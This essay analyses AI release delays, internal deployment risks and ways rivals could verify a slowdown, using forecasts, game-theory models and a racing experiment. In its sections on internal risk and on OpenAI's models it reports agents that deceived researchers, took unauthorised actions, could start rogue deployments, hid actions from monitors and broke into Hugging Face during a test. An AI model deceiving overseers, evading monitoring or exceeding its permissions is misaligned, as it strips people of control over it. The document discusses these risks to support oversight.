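The square root is a convenient assumption rather than an established law, but comparing American and Chinese developers offers a rough check. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* relays an estimate by IFP (the Institute for Progress, an American think tank) that the top American companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones, and that this alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen times as much is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount, it adds 3.25 months, and a developer that gave up a fifth of its computing power would lose about a month. IFP was estimating the effect of a lasting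 difference in total computing power, so this result isn't strictly comparable with the 19 days, but both suggest a loss of weeks.

Some evidence also supports the 10 percent. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate from METR's work at Anthropic that AI's help now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. That number covers all the help researchers get from AI, while the formula uses the improvement from one model to the next. In one of their calculations, AI's effect rises from 1.2 times in May 2026 to 1.7 times in November. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If those three account for the whole rise, each made research about 12 percent faster, on average, than the one before.

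Withholding a model can also reduce the developer's capability lead. If the lost revenue left the developer with 5 percent less research computing power for the four months, the developer would lose about three days of lead by the square-root rule. It could also gain a little lead, because chips that would have served the new model to customers could run experiments instead.

### Why forecasters rank the steps differently

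In the worked example, a six-week pretraining delay costs about 16 times as much as a 14-day wait. Forecasters who model the whole course of AI automation find that the wait costs more. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait while AI took over its research, the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

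A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the same two milestones by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

The forecasts differ from the worked example mainly because they count many waits. Lifland assumes that the 60-to-90-day rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Later models also speed up research by much more than 10 percent, so each wait loses more progress, and the slower research delays the next model too. The pretraining delay happens only once, and other research continues during it. For a six-week delay to set progress back by two or three days, that research has to make up about 94 percent of the lost time, compared with half in the example.

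The two forecasts are less independent than they look, because both use a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project. That model has not predicted recent progress well. Less than three months before METR's findings, the model's most aggressive version gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026. The forecasts also measure how much later a milestone arrives, not how much closer a rival gets. A company estimating how much ground it would lose to competitors from a single delay this winter should probably use the simpler arithmetic, while a legislator considering a rule for the next ten models should give more weight to the forecasts.

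A waiting period would slow AI development only modestly, even by the forecasters' estimates. Amodei hopes pacing could provide an extra year or two for safety work. Gould and Bostock find a 60-day wait would provide only about four months, because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

### The case that a release delay counts

The most direct benefit of delaying release is that outsiders can't misuse the model in the meantime. This benefit is greatest when other people can use the time to protect themselves, as software makers did while Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. It remains even while the developer's staff use the model, because few of the people who might want to attack, for example, a hospital's computers work for the developer.

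Giving up revenue helps to distinguish caution from advertising, though losing money doesn't itself make anyone safer. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. A company that withholds a model it could have sold at a profit loses that profit, whatever its staff do with the model in the meantime.

A delay can also give rivals less reason to speed up and less to copy. In 2023, OpenAI's forecasters expected a later launch of GPT-4 to reduce racing. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers benefit from "drafting" behind American ones, which means training on the answers of their models, adopting methods that have already worked, and buying training data once it gets cheaper. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting.

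The copying happens on a large scale. ChinaTalk cites Anthropic's February 2026 disclosure that Chinese companies had collected about 16 million exchanges with its models, roughly 13 million of them in a MiniMax campaign focused on coding by agents. An Alibaba campaign disclosed in September involved 151 million exchanges. American developers now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests this and other measures have cut the amount of data that copiers collect by 90 to 99 percent. But when a customer runs Claude as a coding agent, its edits and commands still appear on the customer's machine, where anyone can record and train on them. Withholding the model would prevent this copying too.

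ChinaTalk therefore expects that release delays would probably preserve the true American lead and might widen it. If American companies held each model for six months longer, Chinese companies would lose about six months of access to new models they could learn from. The argument is weaker for a developer whose closest rival is another American company with its own frontier model, because that rival has much less to gain from copying.

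ChinaTalk doesn't count a release delay as pacing, since a delay doesn't slow the growth of capabilities. That usage is sensible, but caution is broader than pacing. A chemical company that keeps a poison off the market is being careful about its customers, even if its laboratory research continues at the same speed. Keeping the poison off the market doesn't show whether the company is also being careful about the laboratory.

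### The case that it does not

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) criticises safety policies that focus on testing before public release. Such tests suit cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer, but an AI model can do harm before it is released.

Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, made a broader version of the argument in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). It expected that the most advanced systems would exist first, and perhaps only, inside the companies that built them. A company can use such a system to automate the work of AI researchers, its scarcest resource, without competitors or overseers seeing. Apollo Research was especially worried that a misaligned system might escape control through its role in AI research, and that a company might gather power without outsiders noticing or being able to limit it. It found almost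 no governance of internal deployment.

**The model can speed up its successor.** This was largely a forecast in 2025, but METR's study of Anthropic now provides evidence for it. METR estimates that the pace of progress there has roughly doubled, largely with AI's help. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reproduces the measurement behind that estimate. Scores on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration.

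According to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees with access to the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and METR found these reports hard to interpret, but the best model for research was still one that the public couldn't use.

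**Thieves can steal the weights.** An unreleased model is still on the company's servers, and a thief who copied it could use it without the filters and monitoring that customers face. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon trains a system that can replace its human researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights.

**Accidents can happen inside the company.** In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. They couldn't have made it very hard to shut down, but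 METR expected this to change substantially within months. The break-in at Hugging Face that July, which began in one of OpenAI's own tests, made the danger look less theoretical.

**Outsiders cannot examine the model.** The public can't easily tell how far ahead the unreleased models are. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. At an 80 percent success rate, the Frontier Risk Report put the horizon at about an hour and a half for the best public models and probably three to four hours for the best internal ones, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. If horizons double every four months, the internal models were about four to six months ahead. The uncertainty is large, since the public figure alone could be anything from 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes.

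People who follow AI closely have misjudged what was happening inside AI developers. thezvi points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that, apart from a jump with Mythos, the pace of progress hadn't changed. METR's staff had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

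Even an invited investigation can leave the public with little to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up in AI R&D would show others how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but it means that the better an unreleased model is at research, the less its developer will want to disclose about it.

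**Power gathers in one company.** If a company has a model that is better at research, programming and finding security flaws than anything others can buy, it has an advantage over competitors, customers and perhaps governments. A lead of a few months gives it little power while its nearest rivals have similar models. The lead would matter far more if unreleased models did most of the research, because the company with the best one could pull away from the others before they knew they were behind.

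### Which objections release would answer

Delaying a model's release does little to prevent most of these harms. Whether or not customers had the model, Anthropic's researchers would use it just as much, its weights would be on the same servers, and an agent inside the company could misbehave in the same ways.

Delaying a model's release makes two problems worse. The developer loses the scrutiny of thousands of outsiders who can look for flaws once a model is on sale, and it keeps to itself an advantage that other companies could use to defend themselves or compete. Limited release reduces both problems a little, but the developer chooses who gets access and, as with Mythos Preview, what they may do with it.

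Delaying a release counts as caution about misuse, and a company deserves credit for it when misuse is the main danger. It hardly counts as caution about a model that might deceive its developer, sabotage research or help build a successor that nobody understands. The danger from Mythos Preview was mostly misuse. OpenAI had two cases in 2026 that were closer to dangers from the model itself.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

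OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that, in internal tests, the model didn't follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, and took actions beyond the tasks they had given it. According to NPR, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

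NPR described the decision as a delay, while Gangwar called it a cancellation. Both may be right, because OpenAI will reportedly train the base model further. It would then never sell this version, but it would keep the base model, the most expensive part of its investment, and could sell a later version built on it.

By withholding the model, OpenAI protected customers from an agent that might have opened their apps without permission. It gave up little of its release lead, since it had launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before the announcement. A company interested only in profit might also have hesitated to sell an agent that lies to its users. But customers want agents to be persistent, and OpenAI could have sold this one if it had been willing to tolerate a few more complaints.

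The faults that made GPT-6.1 Astra unfit for customers also made it risky for OpenAI's own staff. An agent that deceives researchers during testing could also deceive them when they use it for their work, and they can give it access to much more valuable systems than a customer can. The decision not to release the model did not reduce that risk. OpenAI had separately paused tool use by its most capable models after the incident of 20 September, which reduced the risk for a few days, but the pause ended on 1 October.

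Further training could remove the faults or merely make them harder to see. If OpenAI penalises the deception it catches, the model may learn to be honest, or it may learn which lies go undetected. OpenAI couldn't find out which had happened by deciding when to release the model. It would need to run tests that had played no part in the training, before staff relied on the new version.

### The long-horizon model

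In the other case, OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that it had paused the internal deployment of a long-horizon model, one built to work by itself on tasks that take many hours or longer, and had then restored it with monitoring. Customers didn't have the model, so delaying its release would have changed nothing.

Here OpenAI paused the activity that was causing the risk. During the pause, the model couldn't damage internal systems through its everyday work or contribute to its successor. Such a pause delays capabilities research as much as a waiting period of the same length, and it also slows safety research.

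At current speeds, a short pause in internal use is one of the precautions that would set a leading developer back least, and it addresses dangers that delaying release for four months would not. The setback will grow as models take over more of the research, which is also when a developer will have the most reason to pause.

Once OpenAI restored the model, safety depended on the monitoring. Good monitoring can be better than a pause, because it works for as long as staff use the model and lets people learn how the model behaves in practice. But it has to catch the behaviour in time, and outside reviewers found that year that agents could have hidden hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. It also has to cover every place where agents run. The agents that broke into Hugging Face that month were taking a test without the safeguards OpenAI had on its products.

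### When a release delay also reduces internal risk

A developer can turn a release delay into protection against its own model if it adds restrictions inside the company:

- Staff test the model before they put it to work, and a bad result can stop internal use as well as release.
- Capabilities researchers work with older models until the developer understands the new one.
- The developer secures the weights before training ends, since a thief has no reason to wait for the launch.
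- Monitoring covers every internal use in which the model can run code or reach other systems, and someone has the authority to stop it at once.
- Outside assessors can study the unreleased model and publish their conclusions about its risks.

Testing before internal use matters most, because the other precautions depend on knowing what the model can do. Anthropic's 24-hour alignment review of Mythos Preview was a small start. A day is enough to notice a model that misbehaves openly, but probably not one that behaves well when it suspects it is being tested.

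Some of these restrictions need people as well as rules. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that companies need to use the extra time "to implement serious preventative controls", which he thought were still missing. A network that keeps an agent off the internet is more useful than a monitor that raises an alarm after the agent has reached it.

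Outside assessments would also need different timing. Assessors have usually examined one model around its public release, which may be months after staff began using it. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for risks from misalignment. An assessor who comes every few months will see the unreleased models then in use, whether or not the company plans to sell them. METR's first attempt still depended heavily on the companies' goodwill, because any of the four could have dropped out without the public learning of it.

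Lifland supports Amodei's proposal to let government block internal training and deployment as well as releases. He expects disputed judgment calls because the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he thinks the proposal is still better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

Under these conditions, withholding a model would use up more of the lead than it does in the worked example. If the leader kept its unreleased model out of capabilities research for the whole four months, it would lose about 11 days of its capability lead if the model could speed up that research by 10 percent. If the model could double the speed, the leader would lose two months, or half its lead.

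## What rivals can observe

A rival can see within minutes that a developer has released a model, but it may never find out whether the developer kept that model out of its own research for 14 days. The less a precaution affects what customers see, the harder it generally is for outsiders to detect. This is a problem for any company that would slow down if the leader did, because it needs to know whether the leader has.

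### Release dates and test reports

General release is the easiest step to observe, since anyone can buy the model and test it. A missing release is much harder to interpret. In 2024 Anthropic promised a large model called Claude 3.5 Opus by the end of the year, then removed the date from its website. The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*, published that November, treated this as one of many signs that AI companies were struggling to improve their models.

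A month later, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relayed a different explanation from the research firm SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis said that Anthropic had finished the model and it worked well, but the company was using it internally to produce training data and score answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Large models are expensive to run. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for the previous Opus and $15 for Sonnet, so it had little reason to sell the large model once the small one had learned most of its skills. If SemiAnalysis was right, the delay had nothing to do with caution, and rivals who took it for a failure underestimated Anthropic.

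The length of testing is the next easiest thing to see, because developers often give dates in their system cards. Outsiders know from these cards that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and that Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. But a card usually comes out after testing ends, which is too late for a rival deciding whether to test for longer. Testers sometimes talk to journalists earlier, as they did about OpenAI in 2025, though usually to complain that they had too little time.

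### What a busy data centre is doing

A large training run needs tens of thousands of chips, and the buildings that house them are hard to hide. Satellite photographs show the cooling equipment, and planning documents and grid connections show roughly how much power a site can draw. An outsider can use this evidence to estimate how large a run the developer could do, but not to tell whether it is doing one.

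The pattern of power use could in principle show whether a developer is training a model or serving users. User demand rises and falls with the time of day, whereas a pretraining run draws nearly constant power for weeks, with sudden drops when something fails. But outsiders rarely have the meter readings, and a developer can run experiments when user demand is low. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to tell from ordinary service because the model spends much of its training time producing answers, as it does for customers.

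Anthropic's postponed pretraining run probably left no trace a satellite could detect, because the chips reserved for it could do other work in the meantime. The model's release date will eventually give rivals a clue, but a longer run or slower testing could also delay a release.

How developers divide computing power between safety and other research is even less visible, since none appears to publish it. Outsiders must rely on indirect signs, such as job advertisements, published research and staff who change teams. Former colleagues and recruiters will notice a move as large as Anthropic's transfer of staff to safety work, but a new job title doesn't show what work someone does.

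Customers may notice when a company is short of chips. Tech Trenches complains that on 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, its programming tool, and didn't restore it until 7 April. Anthropic's staff had begun using Mythos Preview the week before the change, so a suspicious rival might have guessed that the company needed its chips for something new, or equally that Claude Code had too many users.

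Internal use is the hardest thing for rivals to observe. They learned of Mythos Preview from a leak 30 days after staff began using it. From METR's November report they learned of three more unreleased models, the first of which had finished training in July, more than three months earlier, according to The Indian Express.

Leaks may also become rarer. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic plans to move more of its research into the kind of restricted environment where it already trains its most sensitive models. This should make theft harder, but fewer employees will know what the company is training and be able to tell anyone. A developer that secures its models well will need another way to convince rivals that it has slowed down.

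### A delay disclosed to investors

Anthropic's stock market filing of 26 October 2026 gave outsiders a stronger reason than usual to believe a claim of restraint. The company told investors that it had delayed pretraining its next model by over a month, according to Tech Trenches, and warned that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Under American law, investors can sue a company over important false statements in such a filing, so lying there is much riskier than lying in an essay.

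But the legal risk mainly discourages statements that make a company look like a better investment than it is. Anthropic listed the delay among its risk factors, the part of a filing that describes what might go wrong. Investors rarely lose money because a company exaggerated its problems, so the law would do less to stop Anthropic from overstating the delay than from hiding it.

The filing doesn't answer the objection in Tech Trenches that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, because the company's own documents are still the only evidence of that date. Anthropic could easily have avoided this objection by giving its training schedule in the summer to an outside assessor, who could now confirm that the date had changed without publishing the schedule.

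Filings are unlikely to become a general way to verify restraint. Google's parent company and Meta also report to investors, but they are so large that a six-week delay to one training run might be too minor to mention. Privately owned developers have no such duty.

### What METR was able to see

An outside assessor with access to a company's private material can see much more than rivals can. METR had reviewed Anthropic's work before, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the private material it used: five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version of its February 2026 risk report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This access was useful, but METR was still checking what Anthropic had written.

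METR went further in the autumn study, interviewing staff and getting access from 12 August to 29 October to data on training, computing power and the results of unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR estimated that progress had doubled in speed, but thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

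Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's corresponding estimate was 1.9 because it had access to newer, unreleased models and included them. METR cautioned that the index behind the estimate uses tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but said it wasn't confident and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study.

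A rival reading the study would learn that Anthropic was speeding up, which is useful to know because Anthropic is asking everyone to slow down. The study would not show whether Anthropic had kept its later promises, because METR finished on 29 October, before the month in which the postponed run should have begun and a month before Anthropic announced its 14-day waiting period.

According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish wrote that the study began well before Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators and was separate from that promise. thezvi calls the promise excellent but says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully kept it. Both have let evaluators in, but without the complete employee-like access they described, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets, and protecting them from a visitor is expensive and annoying.

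Checking a pause may require less access than METR needed for its study. To confirm that capabilities researchers stayed away from a new model for 14 days, an evaluator would mostly need a reliable log of which jobs used the model and who started them. To confirm that a large run hasn't begun, it would need to see how the company was using its biggest clusters. Neither task requires understanding the company's best ideas. But the evaluator would need the right to report a broken promise without the company's permission, and it would have to be present the whole time, since a company that knew when the visit ended could wait until then to break its promise.

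### Publishing perplexity

In its 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI asked other developers for a promise about superintelligence but proposed no body to enforce it, as Tech Trenches notes. Any limit on model capabilities would also need a measure that companies could compare.

OpenAI has proposed that developers publish their models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model predicts a four-word sentence one word at a time, giving the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product of these is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave the same words probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2 would have a perplexity of the fourth root of 32, or about 2.4. For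 a text of *n* words, perplexity is (1/(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*), where each *p* is the probability the model gave the correct word.

Perplexity usually falls steadily as developers put more computing power into pretraining. A company could publish its model's perplexity without revealing how it trained the model, and rivals would know from a sudden fall that it had made a big advance. If Anthropic had published the perplexity of its best internal model every month in 2026, rivals might have noticed Mythos Preview without a leak.

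The numbers are comparable only if every developer uses the same text and none has trained on it, so an independent party would have to keep the text secret. Developers also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the result unless they all adjust for it. A company that wanted to deceive its rivals could test an older model.

Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or long programming tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, and it may even make those predictions worse. A company could therefore make its models much more dangerous while its published perplexity stayed the same. Perplexity would be most useful for checking a limit on pretraining. Rivals couldn't use it to check whether staff had waited 14 days to use a new model, because using a model doesn't change its perplexity.

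### Counting and monitoring chips

Governments are less likely than companies to let a rival's inspectors read research files. Many proposals for international agreements therefore rely on tracking chips, which are physical objects that only a few factories can make. Governments would register the most powerful chips, and inspectors would visit declared data centres to count them.

Counting chips shows who could train a large model, but not what the chips are doing. Some proposals would therefore have chips record traces of their work, such as an occasional fingerprint of the model's weights. The developer would later hand over a record of its training, and inspectors would repeat a small part of that training on a computer they trusted to see whether the fingerprints matched.

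Another approach is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. A small group can answer users' questions by itself, whereas the thousands of chips in a large pretraining run have to exchange updates constantly. With slow connections between the groups, a data centre could keep serving customers but couldn't easily train a large model. This would largely solve the problem of telling pretraining from ordinary service. It would help less with reinforcement learning, in which many chips can work on separate attempts and exchange results less often.

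The main danger for any such scheme is an undeclared data centre. A country might smuggle chips or make its own, and it would need fewer of them as training methods improve. The Chip Security bill, one of three that Amodei supports according to thezvi, is a modest step towards addressing this. The version introduced in Congress in 2025 would have required exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. Knowing where chips are helps inspectors count them, but inspectors would still need to find out what the chips are computing.

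### How hidden progress tempts a company to cheat

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them. At every moment, each company chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (as fast as possible). Its capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety improves at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the companies do.

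There is no risk of disaster while the more capable company stays at or below the safety level. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits. Until a disaster happens, a company with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns e^(α*A* − β*B*), where α is larger than β. Its profits therefore grow with its own progress and shrink with its rival's, but both companies gain if they advance at the same pace.

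The outcome depends on the danger of racing, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise as a single rate of disaster. If the rate is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the companies can't sustain a slowdown, because each would do better by racing. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, a slowdown is stable and constant racing by both is not. Between the two values, either outcome can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do. In one of their examples, a leader earns about 1.5 percent less by slowing down than by racing if its rival will race regardless. If the rival would join the slowdown, both would be better off.

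The cooperative outcome demands a lot from the leader. If the leader is close enough to the safety level, it slows down or stops while the other company continues at full speed. Once the other company catches up, both advance only as fast as safety does. By then the leader has given up its entire lead, but in return its rival has no reason to race.

All this assumes that each company can see the other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh then add a delay, *L*, between the moment a company develops a capability internally and the moment its rival sees it in a released model. If both have agreed to advance at a fraction *g* of full speed, one of them can secretly advance at full speed for a time *L* before the other notices, which puts it ahead by (1 − *g*)*L*. If *g* is one half and the delay is four months, the cheater gains a lead equal to two months of full-speed work. The rival then starts racing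 too, but it can't go faster than the cheater, so it never catches up. A longer delay makes cheating more tempting because it makes this permanent lead bigger.

The table applies their formula to a simple case in which the risk is the same at any distance above the safety level. It uses the growth and discount rates from one of their examples (α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3, *g* = ½) and treats one unit of time as a year.

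| Chance of disaster during a year above the safety level | Longest delay at which both companies keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| 33 percent | None, because racing always pays |
| 45 percent | About 1 month |
| 53 percent | About 3 months |
| 59 percent | About 7 months |
| 64 percent or more | Any delay |

The months are only an illustration. With this discount rate, a company values a dollar of profit next year at 5 cents, which is unrealistically impatient. In the model, more patient companies find it at least as easy to cooperate. The general pattern is still that, over the middle range of risk, companies can trust each other only if they find out about cheating quickly.

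Holding a finished model back can protect the public from misuse, but it can also make it harder for developers to slow down together, and a single company has little reason to consider that effect. If every developer keeps its finished models internal for four months, each has to guess what the others have been doing in that time. Two companies that could have kept an agreement to slow down with a one-month delay may be unable to keep it with a four-month one.

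A developer can avoid most of this problem by announcing a model before releasing it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and published test results 42 days after its staff began using the model, and released a Mythos-class model to the public 63 days later. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could shorten the delay further by tracking progress inside the company. With monthly reports from an evaluator, developers could hold models back for as long as the risk of misuse required without leaving rivals to guess at their progress.

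The model assumes that a company can't make safety improve faster by moving chips or staff to it, though doing so is one of the main reasons to spend a lead. It also assumes that unreleased AI systems cause no harm and bring no benefit, whereas real ones can escape during tests and help build their successors. Leaving out that help probably makes the temptation to cheat look too small, since a secret system that speeds up research would give a cheating company a growing lead. The model also assumes that both companies know the true risk. A company that considers the danger imaginary will race even if an evaluator is watching everyone.

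### A racing game with 338 players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave when they can see exactly what a competitor is doing. They recruited people online, paired them up and told them to imagine running rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps.

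Choosing Unsafe also earned more points in every round. Each player earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 points and the other 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

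At the end of the game, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the player's share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In a game of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. If both always chose Unsafe, they could expect about 61 points each with the 10 percent maximum, but only about 7 with the 90 percent maximum.

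Players in the 90 percent group nevertheless chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, the same as in the 60 percent group and not much less than the 64 percent in the 10 percent group. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that players facing a 90 percent maximum would be more careful than those facing 60 percent. They had also expected players' appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, to influence how often players chose Unsafe, but found no sign that it did.

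A search for other explanations covered 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest pattern was that players followed their competitors. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the competitor had just done so. A player with a 45 percent chance of choosing Unsafe after the competitor chose Safe would have a 66 percent chance after the competitor chose Unsafe.

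The effect of falling behind was weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe next by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern was if anything reversed, with those further ahead more likely to choose it again.

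The finding about imitation isn't fully secure either. Fernández Domingos and Han planned one analysis in advance that allows for some pairs being more inclined to Unsafe than others. In that analysis, players who had just chosen Safe had only about a third higher odds of switching to Unsafe after a competitor's Unsafe move, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent imitation may therefore come from pairs in which both players liked taking risks. Fernández Domingos and Han call their main findings exploratory and warn against reading them as proof of cause and effect.

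The experiment shows that people will take large risks to win a race even when both would do much better by being careful, and it suggests that they respond to what a visible competitor does. It can't show how a company would behave. A board deciding whether to delay a model has weeks to think and billions of dollars at stake, and it has to deal with staff who may resign, lawyers and regulators. The players couldn't talk or make an agreement, and only the player who took the risk could suffer from it, whereas an AI disaster could harm people who had no say. Each player also saw the competitor's last move immediately, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when progress is hidden.

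### Whether to announce a slowdown

If companies respond to each other at all as the players did, a developer has a reason to make its restraint visible, because a rival can't follow an example it doesn't know about. Amodei, quoted by thezvi, describes a similar process in recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. thezvi thinks the effect is usually good but suspects that some recruits name a practice to fit in, which would give other companies a false impression of how much it matters. The method works only for practices that applicants can see.

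A developer that announces its plans risks showing rivals when to push ahead. Anthropic said its next training run would start in January, which let Google and OpenAI estimate how long they would have before its next large model appeared. They could use that time to win over customers or bring a launch forward. OpenAI gave its rivals less information to plan with in the autumn. It set conditions for resuming training instead of a date, and it waited 22 days to disclose that it had resumed.

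The information is of little use to a rival that is already going as fast as it can. It may change a launch date, but it can't train its next model much faster in response to Anthropic's pause. A rival that had been planning some extra caution of its own is more worrying. It might see a chance to take first place and cancel its extra tests, or it might feel less pressure and keep them. The experiment weakly supports the second possibility, since players were more careful after their competitor made a careful move. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, even a cooperative rival continues at full speed until it has caught up, so its behaviour in the first weeks of a pause would be weak evidence of its intentions.

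A developer could give its schedule and logs to an evaluator that its rivals also trust. The evaluator could confirm every month that the pause was still in force without saying when it would end. Rivals would then know whether the developer was keeping its word, but would find it harder to time a launch to take advantage of the pause. The evaluator could also leave out details of how the company trains its models, which Anthropic wanted to protect when it redacted so much of METR's study.

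Such an arrangement would work best if several developers joined at once. If only one company admits an evaluator, its rivals can check its promises but it learns nothing about theirs, and it may be reluctant to continue if it suspects that a rival is using a much better model internally.
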